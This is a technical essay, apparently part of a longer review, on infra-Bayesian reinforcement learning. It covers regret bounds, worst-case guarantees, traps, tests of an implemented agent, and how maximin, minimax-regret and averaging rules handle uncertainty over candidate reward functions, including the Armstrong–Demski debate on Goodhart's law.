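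Appel and Kosoy extend the theory beyond linear problems. They define a coefficient that measures how much an agent may have to lose while it cannot yet tell its hypotheses apart. If this coefficient shrinks fast enough as the agent's predictions improve, and the agent can learn to predict well enough, regret grows no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. If the coefficient shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve this. For worlds with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where the agent restarts every $H$ steps, they prove a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$ over $T$ episodes. The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$.

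The prediction method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits if the market overestimates the agent's reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No bettor can therefore keep winning forever, so neither kind of error can persist.

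Appel and Kosoy do not offer a fast way to run their algorithms. Kosoy and Pathak give a fast algorithm for linear problems in which the actions and the outcomes each fill a ball. Their proof gave a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to $\sqrt{T}$. But small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with the set of probability distributions over a finite list, make the problem NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP. With this change, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis has no fast way to find its best action, under the same condition.

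All these bounds are for credal sets. In *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits*, a post about the thesis, Kosoy lists extending the bounds to more general infradistributions as an open question.

### How strong the guarantees are

Matolcsi concludes that the general guarantees are "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. The main difficulty is that a guarantee based on the worst case stops constraining the agent once things go better than that worst case. The foolish policy in the world of alternating observations, where each 1 causes a loss of 3, is an example. If the agent's only hypothesis is that anything can happen, the worst case is a 1 at every step, so the guarantee allows a loss of 3 per step. Half of the observations are actually 0, so the policy loses only 2.5 per step on average. It does better than the guarantee requires, even though the free action would have reduced the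 loss to 1.5.

Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and that expects the worst from everything else. If enough good things happen that none of its hypotheses explain, such as the rain stopping or a coin turning up in its pocket, the agent can touch the stove and still do better than any of those hypotheses guarantees.

Matolcsi argues that adding hypotheses limiting the average loss from events unrelated to the stove does not solve the problem, because the average needs a time frame. If the time frame is fixed, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate any useful limit. If it is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis depends on $\gamma$, and the class may no longer be learnable. For example, to test the claim that a stove turns things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, the agent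 would have to spend half its life getting burned.

Kosoy replied in the comments that an agent has to explore, and that early chemists must have looked just as foolish. A natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. This is a fair defence of such algorithms, but the regret bound doesn't require an agent to use one. Kosoy proposed a stricter standard that would exclude the behaviour, then withdrew it because two hypotheses can both be true without sharing an optimal policy.

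The other disagreement concerns whether a manageable set of hypotheses can describe the real world well enough. Matolcsi doubts that theory can settle what "realistic" means here. Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a rich but tractable prior exists, since deep learning does well across many domains with simple algorithms. The later hardness results show how easily tractability can be lost, but they don't refute Kosoy's assumption because they concern worst cases.

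### Low regret on the wrong reward

Kosoy and Pathak present their work as a small step towards solving AI alignment, which they describe as a problem of agents with only partial information about each other's behaviour and goals. In their model, however, the learner knows the reward function from the start, as it does in Kosoy's thesis and in Appel and Kosoy's paper. All three bound the regret for $\tilde R$, even if the designers wanted something else.

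In the traffic example, Kosoy first describes the quality of traffic as including the number of accidents, but the worked version counts only waiting time. If a city cares about both and gives the agent the waiting-time formula, the $\sqrt{T}$ bound holds for waiting time but guarantees nothing about accidents.

An agent with lower regret can get a worse result. If Lever 1's seeds are mouldy but the reward counts them anyway, a bird with no regret under the hypothesis above can stay at Lever 1 and never get a sound seed. A bird that picks levers at random has a lower worst-case reward, but it gets sound seeds at least 20% of the time.

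The guarantee does carry over if the proxy is accurate everywhere. Suppose that $\tilde R$ never differs from the true reward $R$ by more than $\delta$, and write $V_h(R)$ for the value that $h$ guarantees under the true reward. Then

$$J(\pi, \mu, R) \;\geq\; V_h(R) - 2\delta - \varepsilon$$

One $\delta$ covers the error in scoring the agent's policy and the other covers the error in its target. The bound is useful only if the error is small compared with what a good policy can earn, which is a demanding condition. In Van Roy's stepping-stone example, rewards range from −1 to 1,000 and the proxy is wrong by 51 in a single state, or about 5% of the range. The bound then allows a loss of 102 per step, which guarantees nothing because the best policy earns only about 10.

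A wrong reward also affects what the agent believes, because the update rule uses the reward to value lost branches and the learning algorithms use it in other ways. In Appel and Kosoy's market, the pessimistic bettor corrects overestimates of the proxy reward but not of other quantities. Suppose that, under a true hypothesis, at least 70% of the seeds from a lever are sound. The real share is 80%, and the market predicts 90%. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so that hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against it. The overestimate can last forever if the reward counts all seeds, whereas a reward that counted only sound seeds would let the pessimistic bettor profit until the prediction fell.

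The reward also determines which evidence the agent collects. Kosoy's algorithm tries only actions that are best for the proxy reward under at least one hypothesis. An agent rewarded for short waiting times may never test traffic-light settings that prevent accidents but cause delays. If the city later corrects the reward, the agent will have little evidence about those settings.

### Treating the reward as a hidden part of the world

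One possible repair is to treat the true reward as a hidden fact about the environment, since infra-Bayesian agents are good at handling incomplete descriptions. The existing bounds don't cover hidden rewards, because they require a reward that the agent can calculate from its action and its observation.

This obstacle can make a class of reward functions unlearnable. Suppose that both levers always drop a seed and that the seeds look the same to the bird. Under one reward function, only Lever 1's seeds are worth anything, and under the other, only Lever 2's. If the bird spends a fraction $p$ of its time on Lever 1, its regret is $1-p$ under the first function and $p$ under the second. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more however long the bird lives, and the class containing both functions is not learnable.

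The bird could instead put both reward functions into a single hypothesis and leave open which is true. The guaranteed value is then 1/2, which the bird achieves by dividing its time equally between the levers. It now has no regret, but only because regret is measured against this lower value. It will keep dividing its time forever and never find out which seeds are good.

To learn more about the true reward, the agent must observe something that depends on it. The designers could have a person enter a score after each action and use that score as the reward. The agent would then know its reward, and the existing bounds might apply, but they would guarantee high scores, which are another proxy for the true reward.

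Alternatively, the designers could treat a person's behaviour as evidence about the reward. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses have an advantage here because the bird only needs to know a range for how often the keeper complains, and the exact rate may change from day to day. Suppose that when the bird uses Lever 1, the keeper complains at least 60% of the time if mould matters to the keeper, and at most 40% of the time if it doesn't. After about 230 visits to Lever 1, the bird can check whether the keeper complained more than half the time, and its conclusion will be right with at least 99% probability. If the ranges were 30–70% and 20–60%, a keeper who complained half the time would fit both, and the bird couldn't determine whether mould mattered however much data it collected.

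So the agent can learn about a hidden reward if the designers provide a true statement, even a loose one, that links what people do to what they want. If the statement is false, perhaps because the keeper is complaining about the noise, the agent will become confident in the wrong reward. None of the bounds above covers this kind of learning. Kosoy and Pathak mention a neighbouring field, partial monitoring, in which the agent's observations need not reveal its reward. But partial monitoring measures regret against the best action for the true environment or in hindsight, not against a hypothesis's worst case.

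### Why traps defeat learning

The argument about the two reward functions also applies to traps. In Hutter's example, where the first move decides between full reward forever and none, a policy that goes left with probability $p$ has regret $1-p$ if left is the good side and $p$ if right is. The two regrets sum to 1, so no policy learns both environments. Here the agent does find out which environment it is in, but only after making the one choice that matters. An infra-Bayesian agent has the same problem, because its hypotheses can include ones that fully specify a single environment.

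Matolcsi calls traps a big open question, which infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to answer. The theorems assume there are no traps. In a bandit, a mistake in one round doesn't limit what the agent can do in the next, and in episodic problems the world resets after each episode. Kosoy has also proved that certain hypotheses with finitely many states are learnable, provided the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does. The real world doesn't meet this condition, since people and machines can be destroyed.

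Whether something is a trap also depends on the reward. Suppose mouldy seeds permanently damage the bird's health but never stop it from stepping on levers. If the reward counts only seeds, every mistake is temporary, so the class may be learnable, and the bird has to try Lever 1 often enough to find out how many seeds it drops. But each of those trials can do lasting harm to the bird's health. A proof that the agent can explore safely under its proxy reward is therefore no evidence that exploring is safe under the true reward.

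An agent that gives enough weight to a suspected trap can avoid it, but then it may never learn whether the danger was real. A human who knows where the traps are could warn the agent before it acts, but none of these bounds assumes such help.

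## Tests of the first implemented infra-Bayesian agent

Until 2026, infra-Bayesianism consisted almost entirely of definitions and theorems. Aryal and colleagues then implemented part of it as working software with support from the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which runs three-month, part-time projects guided by mentors. Their mentor, Paul Rapoport, had proposed building an agent that converges to optimal policies on problems like Newcomb's. A separate project on SPAR's list, led by Joar Skalse, aimed to find ways of optimising a misspecified reward function with formal guarantees. Rapoport's group did not work on that problem, but their results can be used to predict how their agent would handle a wrong reward.

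### How the program works

The agent plays bandits and problems like Newcomb's, in which only what the agent has learned carries over from one round to the next. Its belief is an infradistribution, a set of a-measures, which it stores as a finite list of the a-measures at the set's corners. For example, if the agent knows only a range of reward probabilities for each of a bandit's two arms (levers), the possible pairs of probabilities fill a rectangle, and the agent needs to store only the four corners.

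Each a-measure also needs a compact form, because no computer can store a separate probability for every endless history. If an arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise 0, the order of the results doesn't matter, so the program records only the number of pulls $N$ and the number of rewards $R$. It stores the distribution as a list of possible reward probabilities $p_i$ with weights $c_i$. The probability of a particular sequence of results is then

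$$\sum_i c_i\, p_i^{R}\,(1-p_i)^{N-R}$$

Suppose an a-measure gives equal weight to reward probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. After seven rewards in ten pulls, Bayes' rule raises the weight on 0.7 to about 97%. The agent does this ordinary updating within each a-measure and looks for the worst case across all of them.

In each round, the agent picks the policy with the best worst case across the a-measures from a fixed list, which can include randomised policies such as "Arm 1 with probability 0.6". It draws an action from that policy and updates the a-measures after seeing the result. The update never creates new corners, so the number of a-measures doesn't grow. The environment receives the policy as well as the action, which lets the program simulate a predictor that knows how likely the agent is to take each action.

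### Known odds, unknown odds and a predictor

Aryal and colleagues first compared the program with an ordinary Bayesian agent. They gave both agents the same possible reward probabilities with equal weights, and stored the infra-Bayesian agent's belief as a single a-measure. With only one a-measure there is no worst case to look for, so the two agents should behave identically. When they used the same random numbers, they did so in all four two-armed bandits tested. This is evidence that the code works, but not that infra-Bayesian agents have any advantage.

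The next test introduced Knightian uncertainty. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and Arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism picks new probabilities within these ranges before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls Arm 2, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4 per pull. It would do so even if Arm 1 had paid better for a long time. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because a hostile mechanism could keep Arm 1's probability high until the agent switched and then lower it.

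Each Bayesian agent in this test is certain of one corner of the rectangle. An agent that is certain of 0.7 for Arm 1 and 0.4 for Arm 2 always pulls Arm 1. If the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 per pull compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's largest possible loss is 0.3 per pull, which occurs when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4.

The agent's rivals in this test are weak. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the rectangle would also choose Arm 2, since its average is 0.6 and Arm 1's is 0.5. They argue, correctly, that the Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the ranges don't supply. But the test shows an advantage only over Bayesians who chose their prior badly.

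The test also compares agents by regret, although the infra-Bayesian agent is designed to maximise its worst-case reward. An agent that pulled Arm 2 with probability 5/8 would have a worst-case regret of about 0.19 per pull, lower than the infra-Bayesian agent's 0.3, provided the mechanism couldn't predict the random choices. But its guaranteed reward would be about 0.36, compared with 0.4 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

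The third test was Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor and the same payoffs as before: 1 dollar in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking only the opaque box pays $10\alpha$ dollars on average and taking both pays $11 - 10\alpha$, so taking only the opaque box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent made the better choice at every accuracy tested.

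Ordinary reinforcement learning can fail here. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) showed that agents that learn a value for each action can settle only on a policy that still looks best once the predictor has responded to it. Taking only the opaque box fails this condition, because an agent that finds 10 dollars there could have had 11 by taking both boxes. Aryal and colleagues' agent avoids this problem by evaluating whole policies. It also found the best policy in games where the agent has to randomise, such as one in which Death waits in whichever of two cities it expects the agent to visit.

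However, the agent had nothing to learn in Newcomb's problem. Its program already contained the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on the policy. The test therefore shows that the agent can calculate the best policy from a correct description of the problem, but does not show that it can learn to converge to that policy, which was the project's original aim. Aryal and colleagues also claim that their agent chooses correctly for the right reason, unlike evidential decision theory, which recommends taking one box because doing so is good evidence that the money is there. The test can't support this claim, because both approaches lead to the same action.

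### The trap bandit

In the fourth test, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-looking arm also has a small chance of paying −1,000 on each pull, a risk that is absent in a safe world. Despite the test's name, this is not a trap in the strict sense, because the agent has the same options afterwards.

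The infra-Bayesian agent gives equal probabilities to the two orders of the arms, but it doesn't assign probabilities to whether the world is safe or risky. It puts these two possibilities into a Knightian union and prepares for the worse one. The Bayesian agents give a risky world a probability of either 99% or 1%. Some are greedy and always take the action that currently looks best. Others use Thompson sampling, in which they pick a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and act as if it were true. Regret is measured in the ordinary way, against the best policy for the actual world.

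| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
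| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The table implies the number of pulls and the chance of a catastrophe, though the paper states neither. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ to the regret, so a regret of 40.0 corresponds to 100 pulls. In a risky world, the highest regret in the table is 960, or 9.6 per pull. The safer arm is worth 0.3, so the trapped arm must be worth −9.3. That is 10 less than the 0.7 it would be worth without the trap, so the −1,000 comes up 1% of the time.

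In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 9.6 amounts to a single pull of the trapped arm. The two arms look the same at first, so the agent can't tell which to avoid. After that, it favours whichever arm seems to give a reward less often, since the other one might be trapped.

The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior has a median regret of 609.6, or 63.5 pulls of the trapped arm. This fits an agent that keeps pulling the arm until the first catastrophe, then stops because the catastrophe proves that the world is risky. At 1% per pull, half of such agents would have a catastrophe within 69 pulls, and 63% within 100. In the runs with a regret of 960, the agent avoided a catastrophe and so kept pulling the arm. Each pull adds 9.6 to the regret whether or not the −1,000 comes up.

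The infra-Bayesian agent's caution leads to high regret in mostly safe worlds. Its median regret of 39.6 means that it chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100, while the greedy Bayesian typically did so once. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the only arm that could give it evidence that the world is safe, so it keeps losing 0.4 per pull.

Avoiding the better-looking arm yields 9.6 more reward per pull in a risky world and 0.4 less in a safe one, so the caution is worthwhile on average if the probability of a risky world is above $0.4/(9.6+0.4)$, or 4%. A greedy Bayesian does the same calculation with its own prior. The Bayesian in the table failed because it gave risky worlds a prior probability of 1%, and one that considered safe and risky worlds equally likely would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. As in the test with the two ranges, the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage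 is over a Bayesian with a particularly unfortunate prior. But designers may not know whether a danger has a probability of 1% or 10%, and they don't have to choose a figure for the infra-Bayesian agent.

The experimenters have to decide which dangers to include. They could have added a third possibility to the union, that the lower-paying arm is the trapped one. Once the agent knew which arm paid more often, that arm's worst case would then be −9.3 per pull and the other's −9.7. An agent choosing a single arm by its worst case would return to the better-paying arm, which is the trapped one in the actual test. The agent's good result therefore depends on a set of possibilities that the experimenters chose to match the danger.

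### What the tests leave open

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret remains linear, so it can keep growing by the same amount per pull forever. This is consistent with the infra-Bayesian regret bounds, which compare an agent's reward with what its hypotheses guarantee. An agent that earns 0.3 per pull in a safe world gets all that it could have guaranteed, given that the world might have been risky, but less than half of what was available.

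The tests also don't isolate the update rule, one of the main differences between infra-Bayesianism and older work on credal sets. Updating plays no role in the test with the two ranges or in Newcomb's problem, and with a single a-measure the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. The update rule could matter in the trap bandit, but Aryal and colleagues did not compare the agent with one that takes the worst case over a set and updates each distribution separately. The results therefore don't show whether keeping track of lost branches helped.

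The program is limited to finitely many outcomes and a small number of hypotheses, and it has no states that its actions could change. Aryal and colleagues say some work on extensions is under way, and name multi-step decisions as a priority. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* provides some of the theory for this. It describes environments with many states in which a credal set governs each move from one state to the next, and gives an algorithm for finding an optimal policy over a limited number of steps. Extending the program to neural networks, which most modern reinforcement learning relies on, would be a further step.

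### Hiding the catastrophe from the reward

In all four tests, the agent receives the true reward. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the trapped arm because its reward function assigns −1,000 to a catastrophe. The agent is uncertain whether the catastrophe can happen, but not about how bad it would be.

A small change to the trap bandit would test what happens when the reward is wrong. The experimenters could give the agent a proxy reward that scores a catastrophe as 0, like any other unrewarded pull, and keep the −1,000 in the true reward that they use to judge the result. Safe and risky worlds would then offer the agent the same proxy rewards, so preparing for the worse of the two would make no difference. The agent should behave like the greedy Bayesian in a safe world and pull the better-looking arm about 99 times out of 100. In a risky world, this would give it a true regret of about 950.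 That is worse than the 609.6 of the Bayesian with the wrong prior, which stopped after its first catastrophe, whereas the proxy reward would give this agent no reason to stop.

A second version could give the agent both reward functions and have it prepare for the worse one. This would need little new code, since the program could evaluate each policy under every combination of a-measure and reward function and keep the lowest value. In a risky world, the agent should then avoid the trapped arm again. If the event turned out to be harmless, avoiding the arm would lower the agent's total reward by about 40 over 100 pulls, as in the published test.

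This version would also be harder for a Bayesian with a bad prior. Suppose it knows the world is risky but gives only a 1% probability to the reward function that counts the event as −1,000. It would start by pulling the trapped arm, as before. But seeing the event would no longer correct its mistake, because the event happens equally often whether or not the designers mind it. Unless someone told it that they do, it would keep pulling the trapped arm for the rest of the run.

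## Average, worst case or regret over several candidate reward functions

An agent with several candidate reward functions can prepare for the worst case, as in the last variant of the trap bandit, but it can also average the candidates or limit its possible regret. Suppose an agent can do a job quickly (action A), do it slowly (action B) or do nothing, and its designers have narrowed the true reward down to two candidates. They give a probability of 0.9 to R1, which counts only the finished work, and 0.1 to R2, which also counts damage that the quick method causes.

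| | R1 | R2 | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 | 24 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4.9 | 4 | 5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Averaging weights each score by its probability and picks A. Maximin ignores the probabilities and picks B, whose worst score is 4. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951, compares each action with the best action for the same reward function. The best score under R1 is 10, so B has a regret of 5 there. The best score under R2 is 4, so A has a regret of 24. The rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is again B. In general it solves

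$$\min_\pi \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \mu, R) - J(\pi, \mu, R) \Big)$$

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends minimax regret when the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well. The decision maker then doesn't have to pick one hypothesis and act as if it were true.

### One more candidate

Suppose the designers add a third candidate, R3, as a precaution. Under R3, almost any interference is harmful, so A scores −100, B scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. The worst case for B is now −1, so the maximin agent does nothing. Minimax regret still picks B, because B's regret under R3 is only 1, which leaves its largest regret at 5.

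The maximin agent gives up 5 points under R1, or 4 under R2, to avoid losing 1 point under R3. It would do so even if the designers thought R3 had a one-in-a-million chance of being right. An agent that averages would stop choosing A once R3 had a probability of about 2%, but would do nothing only if R3's probability exceeded 83%.

This timidity tends to get worse as the set grows. If the set contains a reward function and its exact opposite, and doing nothing scores 0 under both, no action can have a better worst case than doing nothing. Designers therefore have to leave out implausible candidates, and each time they risk leaving out the true reward.

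Implausible candidates can also mislead minimax regret, but toward risk rather than caution. Suppose an extremely optimistic R4 replaces R3 and scores A at 100, B at 1 and doing nothing at 0. B's largest regret rises to 99, while A's is still 24, so minimax regret switches to A despite the damage under R2. Maximin still chooses B. Minimax regret gives a missed gain the same weight as a loss of the same size, so it is less cautious than maximin but also less protective.

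Minimising the largest regret can also favour randomising, and it can leave more than one best rule. In the original example, an agent that may randomise can lower its largest regret from 5 to about 4.1 by choosing A with a probability of 5/29, or about 17%. Few designers would accept a 17% chance of serious damage for that reduction. Such results are common. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study policy choices in which even unlimited data may not reveal the better option. When the data leave enough uncertainty, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and all of them sometimes randomise.

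The choice can also depend on an option that the agent rejects. Suppose we add an action C that scores 30 under R1 and −100 under R2. The best score under R1 is now 30, so B's largest regret becomes 25 while A's stays at 24. Adding C makes the agent switch from B to A, even though it would never choose C. Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, according to the economist Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski replies that this kind of consistency is not a virtue in itself, and that when the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other choice is at least as good in every case and better in some. This defence is fair for a planner with a fixed list of options, but an AI system that keeps discovering new options could often reverse its choices.

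### Scores on different scales

In the original example with two candidate reward functions, adding 30 to every score under R2 gives A a score of 10 under both functions, B scores of 5 and 34, and doing nothing scores of 0 and 30. This doesn't change any preferences under R2, where B is still 24 points better than A. But the maximin agent switches to A, because A's worst case of 10 beats B's 5. Averaging and minimax regret are unaffected, because the added 30 raises every average by the same amount and cancels out of every regret.

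When a reward model is learned from people's choices, only differences between scores affect the fit, so the zero point is arbitrary. In practice, a maximin rule over several such models could therefore depend on their arbitrary zero points.

Multiplying every score under R2 by a positive constant can change what the other two rules choose, even though R2 again expresses the same preferences as before. Doubling the scores makes the averages 5 for A and 5.3 for B, so averaging switches to B. Dividing the original scores by ten reduces A's largest regret to 2.4, so minimax regret switches to A. All three rules therefore need a way to compare a point under one reward function with a point under another.

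Designers can put the candidates on a common scale, for example by giving the worst action 0 and the best action 1 under each. This makes maximin pick B in the original example. But if the agent could also take an action that scores 0 under R1 and −1,000 under R2, rescaling would nearly eliminate the gap between A and B under R2. A's worst case would become 0.98, and maximin would pick A. Another method is to subtract the score of a reference policy, such as doing nothing. That removes the arbitrary 30 but doesn't determine how much a point under one candidate should count relative to a point under another.

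### Whether averaging defeats Goodhart's law

Averaging has a more basic limitation. Expected scores add up, so for any fixed probabilities $p_i$,

$$\sum_i p_i\, J(\pi, \mu, R_i) = J\Big(\pi, \mu, \sum_i p_i R_i\Big)$$

An agent that can learn nothing more about the true reward therefore behaves as if it had a single reward function, the probability-weighted average of the candidates. In the example, that function gives A 7 points, B 4.9 and doing nothing 0. Uncertainty about the reward affects an agent's behavior only if the agent may later receive evidence that changes the probabilities.

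The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong nevertheless argued in 2019 that this uncertainty, if properly represented, defeats Goodhart's law. Suppose a robot crosses a room and crushes whatever is in its way. If its designers add a penalty for running over a baby, it swerves around the baby and crushes some vases. Armstrong proposed that the robot treat the baby as one example of what people value. From a few labelled examples, it might estimate that people value one object in six, and take a longer route that hits fewer objects. People also tend to underestimate how much they will mind the damage afterwards. If the robot notices that they keep raising their estimate and still end up too low, it can move straight to an estimate of one in three.

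Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a mixture of imperfect proxies is itself an imperfect proxy. The mixture may be closer to the true reward, but a strong enough search could still find where it is wrong. Demski also withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning at least handles ordinary regression error, the mildest form of Goodhart's law.

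Regression error arises even when a proxy is right on average. Suppose each action's proxy score is its true value plus a random error with a mean of zero. The true value of the highest-scoring action is usually lower than its score, because choosing the highest score favors actions with positive errors. A Bayesian agent corrects for this by shrinking each score. If true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the best estimate of an action's true value is half its proxy score. Proxy scores of 4 and 3 then give estimates of 2 and 1.5.

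This works only if the agent is right about the errors. If the errors for the first kind of action really have a variance of 9, its expected true value is 0.4, and the agent should have chosen the other action. Demski argues that Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever notice its mistake. A calibrated learner, which checks its estimates against results and corrects any systematic bias, would do better. But it needs many results, so calibration can't help much with extreme actions that the learner has rarely or never tried.

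A team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp worked through such cases in its *AISC team report*. When the size of the error varied randomly between actions, the actions with the highest proxy scores were worth little more than average, and a moderate score was a better sign of value. An agent with ideal beliefs allows for this and avoids Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge permits. But the team concluded that an agent with estimated beliefs is optimising a proxy for the ideal calculation, so the same problem arises with that proxy.

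Demski also asked how much weight the true reward needs. Suppose every score lies between 0 and 1, and the true reward has weight $w$. In the worst case, one plan scores 1 under the true reward and 0 under all the others, while another plan does the reverse. The first plan averages $w$ and the second averages $1-w$. If $w$ is below one half, the agent may choose the plan that is worst for the people it serves. Demski acknowledges that candidates that fit the same human feedback will usually agree more than this. But they agree most about familiar plans, and a powerful search also covers unfamiliar ones.

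Armstrong answered that this calculation assumes value grows in proportion to resources. His 2020 post *When Goodharting Is Optimal* describes a robot that can stand on a left or a right square. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to being rewarded for each turn on the left and 49.9% to being rewarded for each turn on the right. Averaging sends it left forever, although tossing a coin would give each reward function half its maximum and lower the average only from 0.501 to 0.5. If each further turn on the same square is worth slightly less than the one before, the averaging robot keeps returning to both squares. It would also go to a compromise square worth 0.7 under one reward and 0.5 under the other, because the average there is 0.6.

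Armstrong concludes that averaging is reasonably safe if the true reward is among the candidates and isn't penalised for complexity, and if all candidates are on comparable scales and account for any diminishing returns. Armstrong considers the complexity condition the hardest to ensure, because simple proxies tend to leave out what matters most and still receive more weight.

By this point the two mostly agreed about what is needed but disagreed about whether designers can supply it. Requiring the true reward to be among the candidates is the realizability assumption applied to rewards. A participant in the discussion suggested the weaker condition that every plan the true reward would rule out must also be ruled out by at least one candidate. This condition suits maximin, under which a single bad score can block a plan, but under averaging the other candidates' scores can outweigh the bad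 one.

Some disagreement between candidate reward functions may never be resolved. In *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, Armstrong imagines introducing the same person to a question of population ethics in a hundred simulations. The person ends up with one theory in 45 of them, another in 15 and a compromise in 40. No further fact could reveal which answer is the person's real view. The designers could adopt the most common answer, weight the three by frequency, or use something close to the worst case, but choosing among these rules is itself a decision about values.

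### What an answer is worth

If people can tell the agent which reward function is right, it matters whether the agent's decision criterion gives it a reason to find out. Savage objected to maximin in 1951 partly because it can lead a decision maker to ignore any amount of evidence. Manski illustrates this with a medical trial. Suppose an old drug is known to cure 60% of patients and a new one might cure any share. A maximin planner chooses in advance a rule for using the trial's results. If the new drug is worse, any rule that sometimes adopts it cures fewer than 60% of patients on average. Always keeping the old drug guarantees 60%, so the planner keeps it even if the new one cures everybody in the trial. A minimax-regret planner roughly chooses whichever drug has the higher observed cure rate. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that a maximin decision maker ignores the data in a much broader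 class of problems.

One reader of infra-Bayesian theory therefore asked whether a maximin agent would have any reason to learn what people want. If it always expects the worst, learning more might only rule out good possibilities. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives a way to calculate the answer. It measures the maximin value of information as the worst-case result with the information minus the worst-case result without it. Suppose a person will truthfully say whether R1 or R2 is right. The agent would then choose A if R1 is right, scoring 10, and B if R2 is right, scoring 4.

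| Rule | Without asking | After asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 7 | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| Maximin | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | regret of 5 | regret of 0 | 5 |

The maximin agent wouldn't give up any reward to ask which reward function is right. Its worst case is that R2 is right, and it is already taking the best action under R2. It has no objection to asking if that doesn't reduce its reward, and if the answer were R1, it would switch to A and gain 5 points.

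In other cases it would pay a great deal. The bird that couldn't tell which of two levers gave good seeds could guarantee itself only 1/2, while a truthful answer would guarantee 1. In general, a truthful answer is worth

$$\min_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \max_\pi J(\pi, \mu, R) \;-\; \max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi, \mu, R)$$

For a maximin agent, learning about the reward has positive value when no single policy guarantees as much as an informed agent could get under the candidate with the lowest achievable reward. So the agent has reason to learn when the candidates call for conflicting actions, but not when one cautious action already secures that worst-case reward.

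The answer also has to be reliable in every case the agent considers. If the keeper names the right lever at least 80% of the time, following the advice guarantees 0.8, so the advice is worth 0.3. If the agent can't rule out that the keeper is right only half the time, the advice is worth nothing.

As with credal sets, adding mixtures to a set of reward functions doesn't change any policy's worst case, but it can change the value of an answer from the keeper. Suppose the designers allow the keeper's true reward to be an even mixture, under which each lever's seeds are worth 1/2. A bird that knew this would still earn only 1/2, so asking no longer has a guaranteed benefit. If the mixture instead represents a coin toss between the two original rewards, and the keeper reports the result, the answer is still worth 1/2. If policies can be randomised and every mixture counts as a possible true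 reward, perfect information about the reward never has positive maximin value.

Infra-Bayesian agents can avoid some of this reluctance because they average over hypotheses and apply maximin only within each one. If the designers make R1 and R2 separate hypotheses with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent will give up as much as 2.4 in reward to ask. But the designers then have to supply probabilities, which maximin was meant to make unnecessary.

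A minimax-regret agent has more reason to seek information than a maximin agent. In *Minimax and the value of information*, Sadler (2015) finds that in some cases no experiment has any value under maximin, but that it is always possible to devise one that a minimax-regret agent would pay for. Giovanni Parmigiani showed in 1992 that minimax-regret agents refuse to pay for some relevant experiments. Sadler replies that Bayesian agents also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments.

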